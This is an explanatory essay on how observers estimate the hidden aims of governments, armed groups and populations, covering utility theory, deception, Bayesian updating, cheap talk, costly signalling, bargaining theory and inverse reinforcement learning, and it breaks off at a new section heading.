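# Estimating what other parties want when they hide their aims, and what this means for machines that weigh interests

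## What is being estimated, and for what purpose

Governments, armed groups and populations act on aims that outsiders cannot see directly. Diplomats drafting a peace proposal, analysts assessing an insurgent group and aid agencies deciding which district to supply first all need to estimate what other people want, and those people often have reasons to mislead. A government that admits it would settle for half of a disputed province will probably be offered half. Game theorists, political scientists, survey researchers and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem.

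The observer is the person, institution or machine that makes the estimate. The party is the government, armed group or population whose aims the observer is trying to learn. The observer estimates the party's utility function, a numerical description of how much the party values each outcome.

### Utility functions and their scale

Suppose a government holds a province that a neighbour claims. The government may lose the province, share its administration with the neighbour, or keep it outright, and it prefers keeping to sharing and sharing to losing. Any three increasing numbers can represent this ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 19 and 20. Economists call a utility function ordinal if it represents only the ranking. Such a function can predict choices between outcomes that are certain, but not choices that involve risk.

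Suppose the neighbour offers to share the province, and the government believes that if it fights instead, it will keep the province with probability 0.6 and otherwise lose it. If the utilities of losing, sharing and keeping the province are 0, 1 and 2, then fighting has an expected utility of 1.2, ignoring the costs of fighting, and sharing has a utility of 1. If the utilities are 0, 19 and 20, fighting comes to 12 and sharing to 19. We would therefore predict that the government fights in the first case and shares in the second, even though it ranks the three outcomes the same way in both.

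The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the remedy to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The observer looks for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the party finds as good as the middle one. If the government is indifferent between sharing the province and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of keeping it, then sharing has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for losing it to 1 for keeping it. This government accepts the neighbour's offer, because 0.6 is less than 0.75. The utility of sharing reflects the government's attitude to risk. A bolder government, willing to fight at anything better than even odds, would have a utility of 0.5 for sharing and would refuse the offer.

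The two end points were arbitrary. An observer could just as well assign 1 to losing and 5 to keeping, and sharing would then come to 4:

| Outcome | Utility, first scale | Utility, second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the province | 0 | 1 |
| Share it | 0.75 | 4 |
| Keep it | 1 | 5 |
| Fight (0.6 chance of keeping) | 0.6 | 3.4 |

Sharing beats fighting on both scales. In general, if u represents a party's preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because the expected utility of every option changes in the same way and their order stays the same. Choices therefore determine a utility function except for its zero point and its unit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, it is meaningless to call the warmer day twice as hot, or, for the same reason, to say that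 a government values one outcome twice as much as another. Ratios between differences are the same on every scale, so the step from losing to sharing is three times the step from sharing to keeping on both scales here.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists only if the party can compare any two options, doesn't rank them in a circle, and, when it prefers one gamble to another, still does so after the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both. Even if a party meets these conditions, the method relies on choices that nobody will ever offer it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that an actual choice need not reveal a preference, because the chooser may be indifferent and pick at random, or may be mistaken about what is on offer. A government that rejects a ceasefire because it wrongly expects the other side to break the agreement has not shown that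 it prefers war to peace.

### Whose utility

A choice also does not show what is good for the people on whose behalf someone makes it. Some economists identify a preference with the disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice, but neither view makes it a measure of well-being. A president who expects prison after leaving office may prefer a long war to a settlement that would make nearly every citizen better off. A utility function that correctly describes this president's choices would rank the war higher and so misrepresent the citizens' interests.

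It may be unclear whether a state or a population has a single utility function. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finite set of options has even an ordinal utility function if and only if the preferences over it are complete and contain no cycles. A group can fail this test even when each member passes it. For example, a cabinet of three equal factions might have to choose whether to fight on, hold a ceasefire or withdraw. The hawks rank the options in that order. The moderates put ceasefire first, withdrawal second and fighting last. The third faction puts withdrawal first, fighting second and ceasefire last. One majority then prefers fighting to a ceasefire, another prefers a ceasefire to withdrawal, and a third prefers withdrawal to fighting. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, and what the cabinet does will depend on who sets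 the agenda.

An observer has to specify whose preferences the estimates describe. For a government or an armed group, this would naturally be the person or body with the final say, if there is one. A population usually does not decide as a unit, so it makes sense to estimate a distribution of utility functions, meaning how many residents want each outcome and how strongly.

### Predicting a party and weighing its interests

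The purpose of the estimate determines which of these people matter. To predict whether a government will accept an offer, the observer needs to know how the decision-maker ranks the options, its attitude to risk and how likely it thinks each outcome is. The prediction does not depend on the zero point or unit of the decision-maker's utility scale. Citizens' welfare matters only to the extent that the decision-maker cares about it or fears their reaction.

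Weighing interests is a different task because a mediator, or a machine that advises one, may have to choose between plans that help one party and hurt another. That requires comparing the parties' gains and losses on a common scale, which their choices do not provide. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who rank the same holidays in the same order and accept the same gambles among them, although the top destination is a dream come true for one and merely the least bad option for the other.

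The same problem arises in the province. Suppose plan A gives the government its best outcome, with utility 1, and the residents their worst, with utility 0. Plan B gives the government its worst outcome, with utility 0, and the residents a middling one, with utility 0.75. Plan A has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But the observer can multiply all the residents' utilities by 4 without changing any prediction about what they will do, and plan B then wins by 3 to 1. Even correctly forecasting every decision of both parties for a decade would therefore give the observer no basis for choosing between the plans. A common scale for the two parties' utilities has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about deaths and hunger or an explicit moral assumption.

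### Forms of misrepresentation

Both uses work less well when the party misleads the observer. Misrepresentation is any statement, action or silence meant to give the observer a false belief about the party's utility function. In VPM's excerpt from *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer similarly focuses on whether a speaker says what he believes, not on whether he turns out to be right. A government that sincerely misjudges its own prospects is mistaken, but it is not misrepresenting anything.

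False statements are the plainest form of deception. Mearsheimer's everyday example is the buyer or seller of a house who lies about his reservation price, the price beyond which he would walk away. That price is a fact about the person's utility function, so the bluff is a small case of the problem diplomats face. True statements can mislead as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition Mary has not lied, since she believes what she said. Mearsheimer would call it a lie, because his definition includes arranging true facts to imply something the speaker knows to be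 false. An observer who checks only whether each sentence is true will miss the deception. This matters because Mearsheimer expects leaders to prefer spinning and concealment to outright lies, which carry more shame if they are discovered.

Actions can mislead without any statement. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer deceives people but, on the traditional definition, tells no lie. Armies also deceive through actions. The Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a US field manual, defines a feint as an attack that makes contact with the enemy in order to deceive him about the place or time of the main attack. A demonstration is a similar show of force without contact. Both usually hide the attacker's plan but not the general aim, since the enemy knows that the attacker wants to win. But actions can hide aims too. A government might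 move two divisions into a province that it would gladly trade away, so that the neighbour overestimates how much it must offer in exchange.

Silence and ambiguity are harder to catch, since there may be nothing to check. Don Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths and omissions can be as common and as dangerous as lies. According to Mearsheimer, two captured al-Qaeda figures told their interrogators that Osama bin Laden had considered an alliance with Saddam Hussein and decided against it, but the Bush administration did not tell the public this before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Mearsheimer thinks an audience can defend itself fairly well against concealment by asking questions, though he grants that it may not know which questions to ask. That defence works better for a legislature than for an observer of a hostile power, because a hostile power has no obligation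 to answer.

The Department of the Army also distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity, by presenting an enemy with several plausible courses of action, from deception that reduces ambiguity by confirming what the enemy already believes. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies learned that Hitler expected an invasion near Calais, and they reinforced that expectation. Deception that confirms a belief leaves an observer feeling well informed, whereas an observer faced with ambiguity at least knows that the evidence is poor.

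### Types, evidence and equilibrium

The observer starts with a list of utility functions that such a party may have. Each is called a type, and the party knows which type is its own, but the observer does not. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how software agents model one another, Albrecht and Stone (2017) trace the idea to the game theorist John Harsanyi's 1967 work. They use "type" slightly more broadly, to mean a complete specification of how an agent behaves. A utility function becomes a type in their sense once the observer adds a rule for how a party with that function would act.

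Suppose the government with the disputed province is either a high-value type, which values the province highly, or a low-value type, which does not. The observer thinks the two are equally likely, so the prior (the probability before any evidence) is 0.5 for each. A neutral state then offers to mediate, and the government refuses. The observer judges that a high-value government would refuse with probability 0.6 and a low-value government with probability 0.2. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed act given each type.

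Of 100 such governments, 50 would value the province highly and 30 of those would refuse. Of the other 50, 10 would refuse. So 30 of the 40 refusals come from governments that value the province highly, and the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 0.75:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the government had accepted, the same rule would have lowered the probability to one third. The strength of the evidence depends only on how much the two likelihoods differ. The observer learns nothing from an act, or from silence, if both types would choose it equally often.

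Albrecht and Stone note that the method often needs only a few observations if the true type, or one close to it, is on the observer's list. If it is missing, the predictions can be wrong, and the error doesn't show in the probabilities, which always add up to 1 across the listed types. For example, the government may have refused because it distrusts this mediator. If this third type is added with a prior of 0.2 and a refusal probability of 0.9, and the other two priors are cut to 0.4 each, the probability that the government is of the high-value type after the same refusal is 0.48 instead of 0.75.

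The likelihoods may also shift because the party can anticipate the observer. If a government that cares little for the province learns that outsiders read refusal as a sign of resolve, it has a reason to refuse more often. Once it too refuses with probability 0.6, the posterior falls back to 0.5 and refusal no longer helps the observer tell the two types apart. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, where such adjustments stop. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody would gain by changing their own while the others keep theirs. With hidden types, a strategy specifies what each type would do, and the observer's beliefs have to fit those strategies. An equilibrium can be unfair, or even a war, and real parties do not always reach one. Albrecht and Stone report a proof that players' predictions of one another become accurate over repeated play if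 their beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. They also report that in certain games players cannot both hold correct beliefs and play optimally.

An observer first judges how far to trust a party's statements, then infers its aims from its actions, and then considers whether it chose those actions to mislead. Computer scientists have partly automated the second step, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. These methods need to be adapted for governments, armed enemies and local populations. The observer should test the resulting estimate before giving it any ethical weight, and only then decide how much of the judgement to leave to a machine.

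## Judging what a party's statements are worth

A party's own statements are usually the first evidence an observer gets. Like any act, a statement is evidence of a party's aims only if parties with some aims are more likely to make it than parties with others. That depends on what each party would gain by being believed.

### A dispute over 100 units

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two players can split $100, or either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. A theory of war between rational leaders therefore has to explain why they miss such a split. Fearon gives two main explanations. The first is that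 leaders know things about their own strength and determination that the other side doesn't, and have reasons to misrepresent them. The second is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal later. This can cause war even between states that know each other's aims, so a failed negotiation doesn't prove that anyone was hiding anything.

We can see how misrepresentation leads to war by changing the numbers. States A and B dispute 100 units of territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer harm equal to 20 units, so war is worth 40 to A. B would win with probability 0.4, and only B knows how much harm it would suffer. A tough B would suffer 10, which makes war worth 30 to it, and a weak B would suffer 40, which makes war worth 0. Harm in this model is measured relative to the value of the prize, so a tough B may be a government that cares more about the land. A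 makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. We assume that B accepts if accepting and fighting are equally good for it.

| | A demands 70 | A demands 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B is tough | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | War: worth 40 to A and 30 to B |
| B is weak | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | B accepts: A gets 100, B gets 0 |

If A thinks B is weak with probability q, A expects 100q + 40(1 − q), or 40 + 60q, from demanding 100. When q is above 0.5, this is more than the 70 that a tough B would concede. If q is 0.6, for example, A expects 76 and so demands 100, which leads to war if B is tough. The war wastes 30 units, and A bears the whole loss because it gets 40 instead of 70.

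A wants to know whether B is weak or tough, but it can't find out by asking. A weak B gets 30 if A believes it is tough and 0 otherwise, so it would claim to be tough. A tough B gets 30 either way and has no reason to deny its toughness. A hears the same claim from both and still thinks B is weak with probability 0.6. Fearon proves a more general version with many possible cost levels. Unless A chooses its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and war is just as likely as if B could not speak. B's choice of words may shift A's beliefs a little, say to 0.55 after one phrase and 0.65 after another, but never enough to change the demand.

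Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, and German leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Parties sometimes understate their resolve or strength. The German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly he supported Austria so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. He also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Japan had reason to hide its strength before its 1904 war with Russia. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan wanted a compromise, but Russia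 had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of the Japanese army. An observer has to work out whether a party would want to overstate or understate its position before correcting for the bias.

### When interests partly agree

B's claim to be tough is cheap talk, meaning a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the number. The more similar their preferences are, the more the sender can convey.

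For example, a relief agency may have to decide how much grain to send to a district. The governor knows the need, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes. The agency wants to send what the district needs, while the governor wants 10 tonnes more. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the amount sent and the amount it wants. If the agency believed exact figures, a governor who needed 40 tonnes would report 50. The agency would learn to subtract 10, the governor would then add 20, and exact figures would soon be useless.

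A coarser report can still be honest. Suppose the governor says "low" if the need is below 30 tonnes and "high" otherwise, and the agency sends 15 or 65 tonnes, the middle of each range. A governor who needs 20 tonnes wants 30. Saying "low" leaves him 15 tonnes short, but saying "high" brings him 35 tonnes too many, so he tells the truth. The cutoff is 30 because a governor who needs exactly that much wants 40, which is 25 tonnes away from either delivery.

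The same calculation gives the largest number of ranges that the governor can credibly distinguish:

| Extra grain the governor wants | Ranges he can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 7 |
| 5 tonnes | 3 |
| 10 tonnes | 2 |
| 25 tonnes or more | 1, so his report is worthless |

Even when a report could be informative, there is another equilibrium in which the governor says anything and the agency ignores him. The best case therefore depends on the two agreeing on what the words mean. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, supplies a correct proof, and confirms the theorem.

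The governor stays honest because he doesn't want the district to get more grain than it can handle. State B has no similar reason to limit its exaggeration, since it always wants A to demand less. An observer should therefore ask whether a party would regret it if the observer believed an exaggeration. An ally's request for troops can be informative because the ally may not want so many that they take over its capital.

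A statement that the observer can check is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models silence is revealing because a party with good news would normally show it. If B could let A's officers count B's reserves but refused, A would have some reason to think B was weak. But Japan's secrecy in 1904 shows that this inference is risky, since a strong party may also keep its strength secret to protect its war plans.

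### Paying to be believed

When a party's words alone aren't convincing, it can do something that wouldn't be worthwhile unless it had the aim it claims. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can do this. They can "sink costs" by spending resources up front, for instance to mobilise troops, or "tie their hands" by making a commitment that their domestic audience will punish them for breaking.

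In the dispute over 100 units, the tough B has no reason to sink costs to persuade A, because it gets 30 whether or not A believes it. Sinking costs can help a government that holds an island which a neighbour would seize unless it expected a war. Suppose the island is worth 80 to a determined government and 20 to an unconcerned one. In a war, either would keep the island with probability 0.5 and lose 20 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 20 to the determined government and −10 to the unconcerned one, which would rather give up the island and get 0. Being believed determined is worth 60 to the determined government (80 instead of 20) and 20 to the unconcerned one (20 instead of 0). A garrison that costs 30 and has no military use is therefore worth building only for the determined government, so a neighbour that sees one can infer that the government is determined.

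Suppose instead that the leader ties his hands by publicly vowing to fight for the island, and would suffer a political loss of 15 if he then backed down. The unconcerned government would now rather fight, at −10, than back down, at −15. The neighbour is right to stay away, but it would be wrong to infer that the government values the island. The neighbour has learned what the government will do, and perhaps how much the leader fears his voters. A vow is therefore weaker evidence than the garrison for an observer who wants to estimate the government's utility function, and not just predict its next move.

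Neither method makes a crisis safe. Fearon pointed out in his 1995 article that signals such as mobilisation often work because they create a real risk of war that a less determined state would be less willing to take. A state may rationally accept some risk of a war it doesn't want to show that it is willing to fight.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that Fearon's list is incomplete. A government that stations nuclear weapons abroad has to keep paying for them, and Quek calls such future payments installment costs. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the party recovers part of them if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are largely wasted in peacetime but reduce losses in a war. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of US personnel from the base at Guantánamo in Cuba. According to Quek, the intelligence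 Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement included a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps reduced what the United States stood to lose in a battle, though neither would have helped it win.

### How people read these signals

A signal can only inform an observer who interprets it correctly. To test this, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They all read about country X, which threatens war unless country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one of the four kinds of cost and a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Respondents then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out its threat.

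With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat that cost 2 was no more credible than a free one, while a threat that cost 10 was much more credible. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible at both levels. People seem to ignore small costs. That may be sensible if a bluffer could easily afford them, but the scenario included no information about what a bluffer could afford.

These respondents were ordinary citizens reading about imaginary countries, and they knew exactly what each signal cost. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, whose judgement is closer to that of real decision-makers. Tying hands and sinking costs each made a country look more resolved to both the politicians and the public. This suggests that results from ordinary citizens have some value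 as a guide to leaders.

In surveys, people say that costly signals persuade them, but in games and in history they often act as if they weren't persuaded. In Quek's earlier experiment, a signalling game from 2016, players who had been randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did contain information. But the players on the other side gave way equally often whether or not they saw it. Quek also cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that the fear of domestic punishment played a crucial role in any of them. An observer shouldn't rely on intuition to notice how costly a signal was, and a party that sends a costly signal shouldn't assume that anyone has understood it.

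### What holds for any bargaining procedure

In the dispute over 100 units, A makes one demand and B cannot make a counteroffer. Real negotiators haggle, call in mediators and walk out. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked which conclusions hold for every bargaining procedure in which either side can always choose to fight instead of accepting a deal.

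There are endless possible procedures, but Fey and Ramsay only had to study those in which both sides report their types and neither side gains by lying. If none of these always avoids war, no procedure does. This follows from what game theorists call the revelation principle. A clerk could reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each side for its type and then making the moves that type would have made. Lying to the clerk would amount to copying another type's moves, and in equilibrium no type gains by doing that, so both sides answer honestly.

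They found that the outcome depends a good deal on what the states are uncertain about. If they know each other's chances of winning but not each other's costs, some procedures always keep the peace. An arbitrator can offer each side a share equal to its chance of victory, here 60 for A and 40 for B. Both types of B prefer 40 to fighting, and A prefers 60 to the 40 it would get from war. So Fearon's conclusion that hidden costs lead to war does not always hold. But A would have to give up its power to make the final demand, and it expects 76 from using that power to demand everything.

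The arbitrator's offer also works only because it doesn't depend on whether B is tough. Fey and Ramsay prove that a tough type can expect a better outcome than a weak type only if there is some chance of war. If peace were certain and tough parties got better terms, every weak party would act tough. So if a negotiation was never going to end in war, a party cannot have gained better terms from its hidden resolve, and a good settlement is poor evidence that it had any.

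Uncertainty about military strength is a harder problem. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing 100 units. The strongest possible A expects to win a war with probability 0.8, and the strongest possible B expects to win with probability 0.7. To accept peace, they would need 80 and 70 units, minus their costs of war. If those costs total 30, the two sides together need 120 units, but only 100 are available. Giving a weaker side less doesn't solve the problem, because it would pretend to be strong. No procedure can then guarantee peace unless an outsider adds at least 20 units. If the costs of war totaled 50 or more, a fixed division could satisfy both sides, whatever their strength.

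In a 2007 draft, Fey and Ramsay also considered states that know only what war is worth to them and that war is wasteful. If every such combination of values is equally likely, no procedure always avoids war. The best procedure settles the disputes in which war would be most destructive and lets the sides fight some of the others. A mediator therefore can't always prevent war by improving communication, but doing so may still greatly reduce the risk.

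### The case for plain words

Diplomats spend much of their time talking in private, which would be odd if their words meant nothing. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) summarises several reasons why unsupported statements might be credible. Anne Sartori argues that states need a reputation for honest bargaining, which makes them reluctant to bluff. Shuhei Kurizaki shows that states may threaten each other privately to avoid arousing public feeling in the threatened country. Trager also describes forms of communication that become possible when states can prepare for a conflict, for instance by striking first or changing their alliances.

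The argument from reputation holds in some cases, and Fearon accepted it in a footnote for states that expect to deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations. Suppose a weak B gains 30 by passing as tough but, if caught, loses a reputation worth 90 in future disputes. It should bluff only if the chance of being caught is below one third. But a bluff that works may never be discovered. If A believes B and demands only 70, nobody finds out whether B would have fought over 100. Reputation is therefore a better safeguard for claims that events will soon test, such as a promise to withdraw by Friday, than for claims about what a party would have done.

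Making a threat privately lets the threatened government give way without humiliating itself in front of its own public, which makes a concession more likely. But a government that doesn't care about the issue can make the same threat, and secrecy removes the domestic punishment that might have deterred it from bluffing. Trager's point about preparations seems stronger the more likely a threat is to provoke the other side into arming or attacking first, because a government that doesn't care about the issue has little reason to take that risk.

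Words alone can be credible, but only if the speaker has a reason not to lie. An observer who trusts a private assurance should be able to identify that reason.

### From a statement to a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that one type would make it, divided by the probability that the other type would. The observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds. The government's refusal of mediation had a ratio of 3, so it turned even odds into odds of 3 to 1.

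To estimate the ratio, the observer should first write down what the party said, to whom, and what else it could have said, including nothing. For each type, the observer then estimates what any listener, including the observer, would do if they believed the statement, and how much that type would gain. The observer subtracts the type's losses from this gain, counting money already spent, punishment at home for backing down, and the loss of reputation multiplied by the chance of being caught. If both types still gain overall, the ratio is close to 1. If only one does, the ratio may be large, but the observer should not use a probability of zero for the other type, because leaders miscalculate and observers misjudge their incentives. If there are records of similar parties in similar situations, the observer can check these estimates against how often those parties made such claims.

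Suppose A applies this to B's claim to be tough. A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, so the odds that B is tough are 2 to 3. A tough B would make the claim with probability 0.95, and so would a weak B that doesn't care about its reputation. But A thinks there is a 30% chance that B does care, in which case a weak B would make the claim with probability only 0.2. A weak B would therefore make the claim with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95 / 0.725, or about 1.3, so the claim lowers A's probability that B is weak from 0.6 to 0.53.

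A's best demand changes only if that probability falls to 0.5, which would take a ratio of 1.5. So B's claim is some evidence, but too weak to change A's demand. It's useful for the observer to calculate this threshold before spending time refining the evidence, because it shows how strong the evidence has to be.

Now suppose B also evacuates its border villages, which a tough B would do with probability 0.6 and a weak B with probability 0.2, regardless of what it has said. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the probability that B is weak falls to 0.28, and A should now demand 70. A can multiply the ratios only if the second piece of evidence is new. If ten of B's ministers repeat the claim from the same briefing paper, A should count it once.

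## Inferring aims from actions, and what actions leave open

An observer who can't rely on what a party says can study what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a utility function, which computer scientists usually call a reward function, and the machine learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts from the actions and computes a utility function that would explain them. This is easiest when the party doesn't know that anyone is watching, or doesn't care, because it then has no reason to act to mislead the observer.

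### From a journey to a range of utilities

Suppose an armed group is camped in a village. Satellite images show it leaving, spending a day in a flooded valley and settling in a town on the other side. An observer lists the places the group can be, the moves it can make from each, and where each move leads. The observer also has to assume how the group decides. We assume it picks the plan with the highest total utility, where each day's utility counts 10% less than the previous day's.

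The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a day in the village can count as 0 and a day in the valley as −1. If a day in the town is worth t, leaving is worth −1 + 0.9t + 0.81t and so on, which comes to −1 + 9t. Staying is worth 0. The group left, so t is at least 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose also that the group had stayed in the village in an earlier year, when the crossing took two days and nobody expected that to change. Leaving would then have been worth −1.9 + 8.1t, so t is at most about 0.23.

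Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the classical method as a finite list of such inequalities, one for each alternative action in each situation. Many utility functions usually satisfy them all. If we hadn't fixed the valley at −1, a utility of zero for every place would also have fitted, because a group that doesn't care where it is might do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the first algorithms, by Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, chose the utility function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This choice is a convention and adds no evidence.

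The answer also depends on the rule we assumed. If the group counts each day 20% less than the day before, the same two decisions imply that t is between 0.25 and 0.56, which doesn't overlap with the first range. A patient group that mildly prefers the town and an impatient group that strongly prefers it would have made the same journey.

### Choices that vary

Parties don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Most later methods therefore assume that a party usually, but not always, picks the option it values more. In the logit choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(c × u), where u is the option's utility and c is a consistency parameter. A party with c = 0 chooses at random, and a party with a very high c almost always picks the best option. If there are two options, the observer can work backwards from how often the party picks each:

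difference in utility = ln(share of first option / share of second option) / c

Suppose an armed group smuggles a truckload of fuel every night, and a hidden camera shows that it takes the northern road 73% of the time and the southern road 27%. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so if the group's consistency parameter is 1, the northern road is worth about 1 unit more to it than the southern road. If the parameter is 2, the difference is about 0.5. A careful group with a slight preference can therefore divide its trips in the same way as a careless group with a stronger one.

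This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting next week's trips, but it does if someone wants to change the group's behaviour. Let one unit of utility be worth $100 to the group, and suppose a local commander starts charging $70 for the use of the northern road:

| Consistency parameter | Northern road's advantage | Trips by the northern road after the toll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 57% |
| 2 | $50 | 40% |

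Filming more nights would reduce the sampling error, but the observer still could not tell which row is right. A 95% confidence interval for the logarithm runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 after 100 nights, and from about 0.95 to 1.04 after 10,000 nights. A utility function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Here, only the product of the consistency parameter and the utility difference is identifiable.

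The observer can separate the two by watching a choice whose stakes are known. If one of two dealers charges $100 more for the same fuel, and the group goes to the cheaper dealer 88% of the time, the group's consistency parameter is 2. But the observer has to assume that the group chooses roads as carefully as it chooses dealers.

Some inconsistency helps the observer. If every truck took the northern road, we would know that the group preferred it but not by how much. But inconsistency only helps if the errors are random. The group may avoid the southern road because it wrongly believes there is a checkpoint on it. It would then repeat the error every night, and an observer using the logit model would take it for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans and colleagues with showing in 2015 that people's systematic biases can distort the method's results in this way.

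### Testing whether any utility function fits

Before estimating a utility function, an observer may want to know whether the party's choices fit one at all. The economist Sydney Afriat published a test in 1967 that requires no assumption about the shape of the function except that more is better. The observer needs to know what the party could have afforded as well as what it chose. Suppose two militias each spend 12 a month on fuel and food:

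| | Price of fuel | Price of food | Militia X buys | Militia Y buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 fuel, 2 food | 2 fuel, 5 food |
| Month 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 fuel, 8 food | 5 fuel, 2 food |

In each month, militia Y could have made the other month's purchase for 9 and had money left over. So it must have preferred the month 1 purchase when it chose in month 1, and the month 2 purchase when it chose in month 2. No single utility function fits both preferences. Militia X's choices contain no such contradiction, because in each month the other month's purchase would have cost 18, more than it spent.

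With more months, a contradiction may be a longer circle of preferences, like the divided cabinet's. Afriat proved that if there is no such circle, some utility function fits the data. To find one, a computer looks for a utility level u for each month's purchase and a positive number λ for each month, which is the value of one more unit of money. For every pair of months j and k, these have to satisfy

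u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k × (cost of purchase j at month k's prices − cost of purchase k at month k's prices)

For militia Y the bracket is −3 in both directions, so each purchase would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. For militia X it is 6 in both directions, and there are many solutions, with the month 1 purchase better in some and the month 2 purchase better in others. Fifty months of data would give 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which is a routine problem for linear programming.

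The result is a set of utility functions that are all only ordinal, but they still allow some prediction. Krishnamurthy keeps every future choice that would not contradict the past ones. Suppose that in month 3 both goods cost 1 and militia X spends 10. It will buy between 2 and 8 units of fuel. If it bought 9 fuel and 1 food, for example, it would be passing over its month 1 purchase, which it could afford in month 3. But in month 1 it passed over 9 fuel and 1 food, which would have cost only 11.

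Any series of purchases would pass the test if prices and spending never changed, so passing means little unless the observer has seen the party face different trade-offs. A party that fails isn't necessarily irrational. A militia may have changed its commander between the two months, or the observer may have miscounted the fuel.

Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, applied the test to an enemy radar that adapts its operation to what it detects. They wanted to find out whether such a radar maximises some utility function, meaning that it follows consistent priorities its designers built in, and to predict what it would do next. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones that the observer controls. The share of time it spends on each drone corresponds to a purchase. In Krishnamurthy's later account, the price of a drone is how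 precisely the radar can already predict its position, and the radar's limited capacity is its budget. A drone that manoeuvres erratically is harder to predict, so its price is lower. The observer can change the prices by flying the drones differently, and uses detectors on the drones to estimate how much time the radar gives to each.

A militia's prices come from a market, but an analyst has to construct a radar's prices and budget from a model of how it tracks targets. If that model is wrong, a radar with consistent priorities may fail the test. Errors in measuring the signals can also cause false failures, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a statistical version of the test and a method for choosing manoeuvres that make a wrong result less likely. They assume that the radar responds as well as it can, but note that a radar aware of the probing might respond badly on purpose. Krishnamurthy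 later developed this idea into a procedure for hiding a radar's utility function.

### What a party wants and how well it plans

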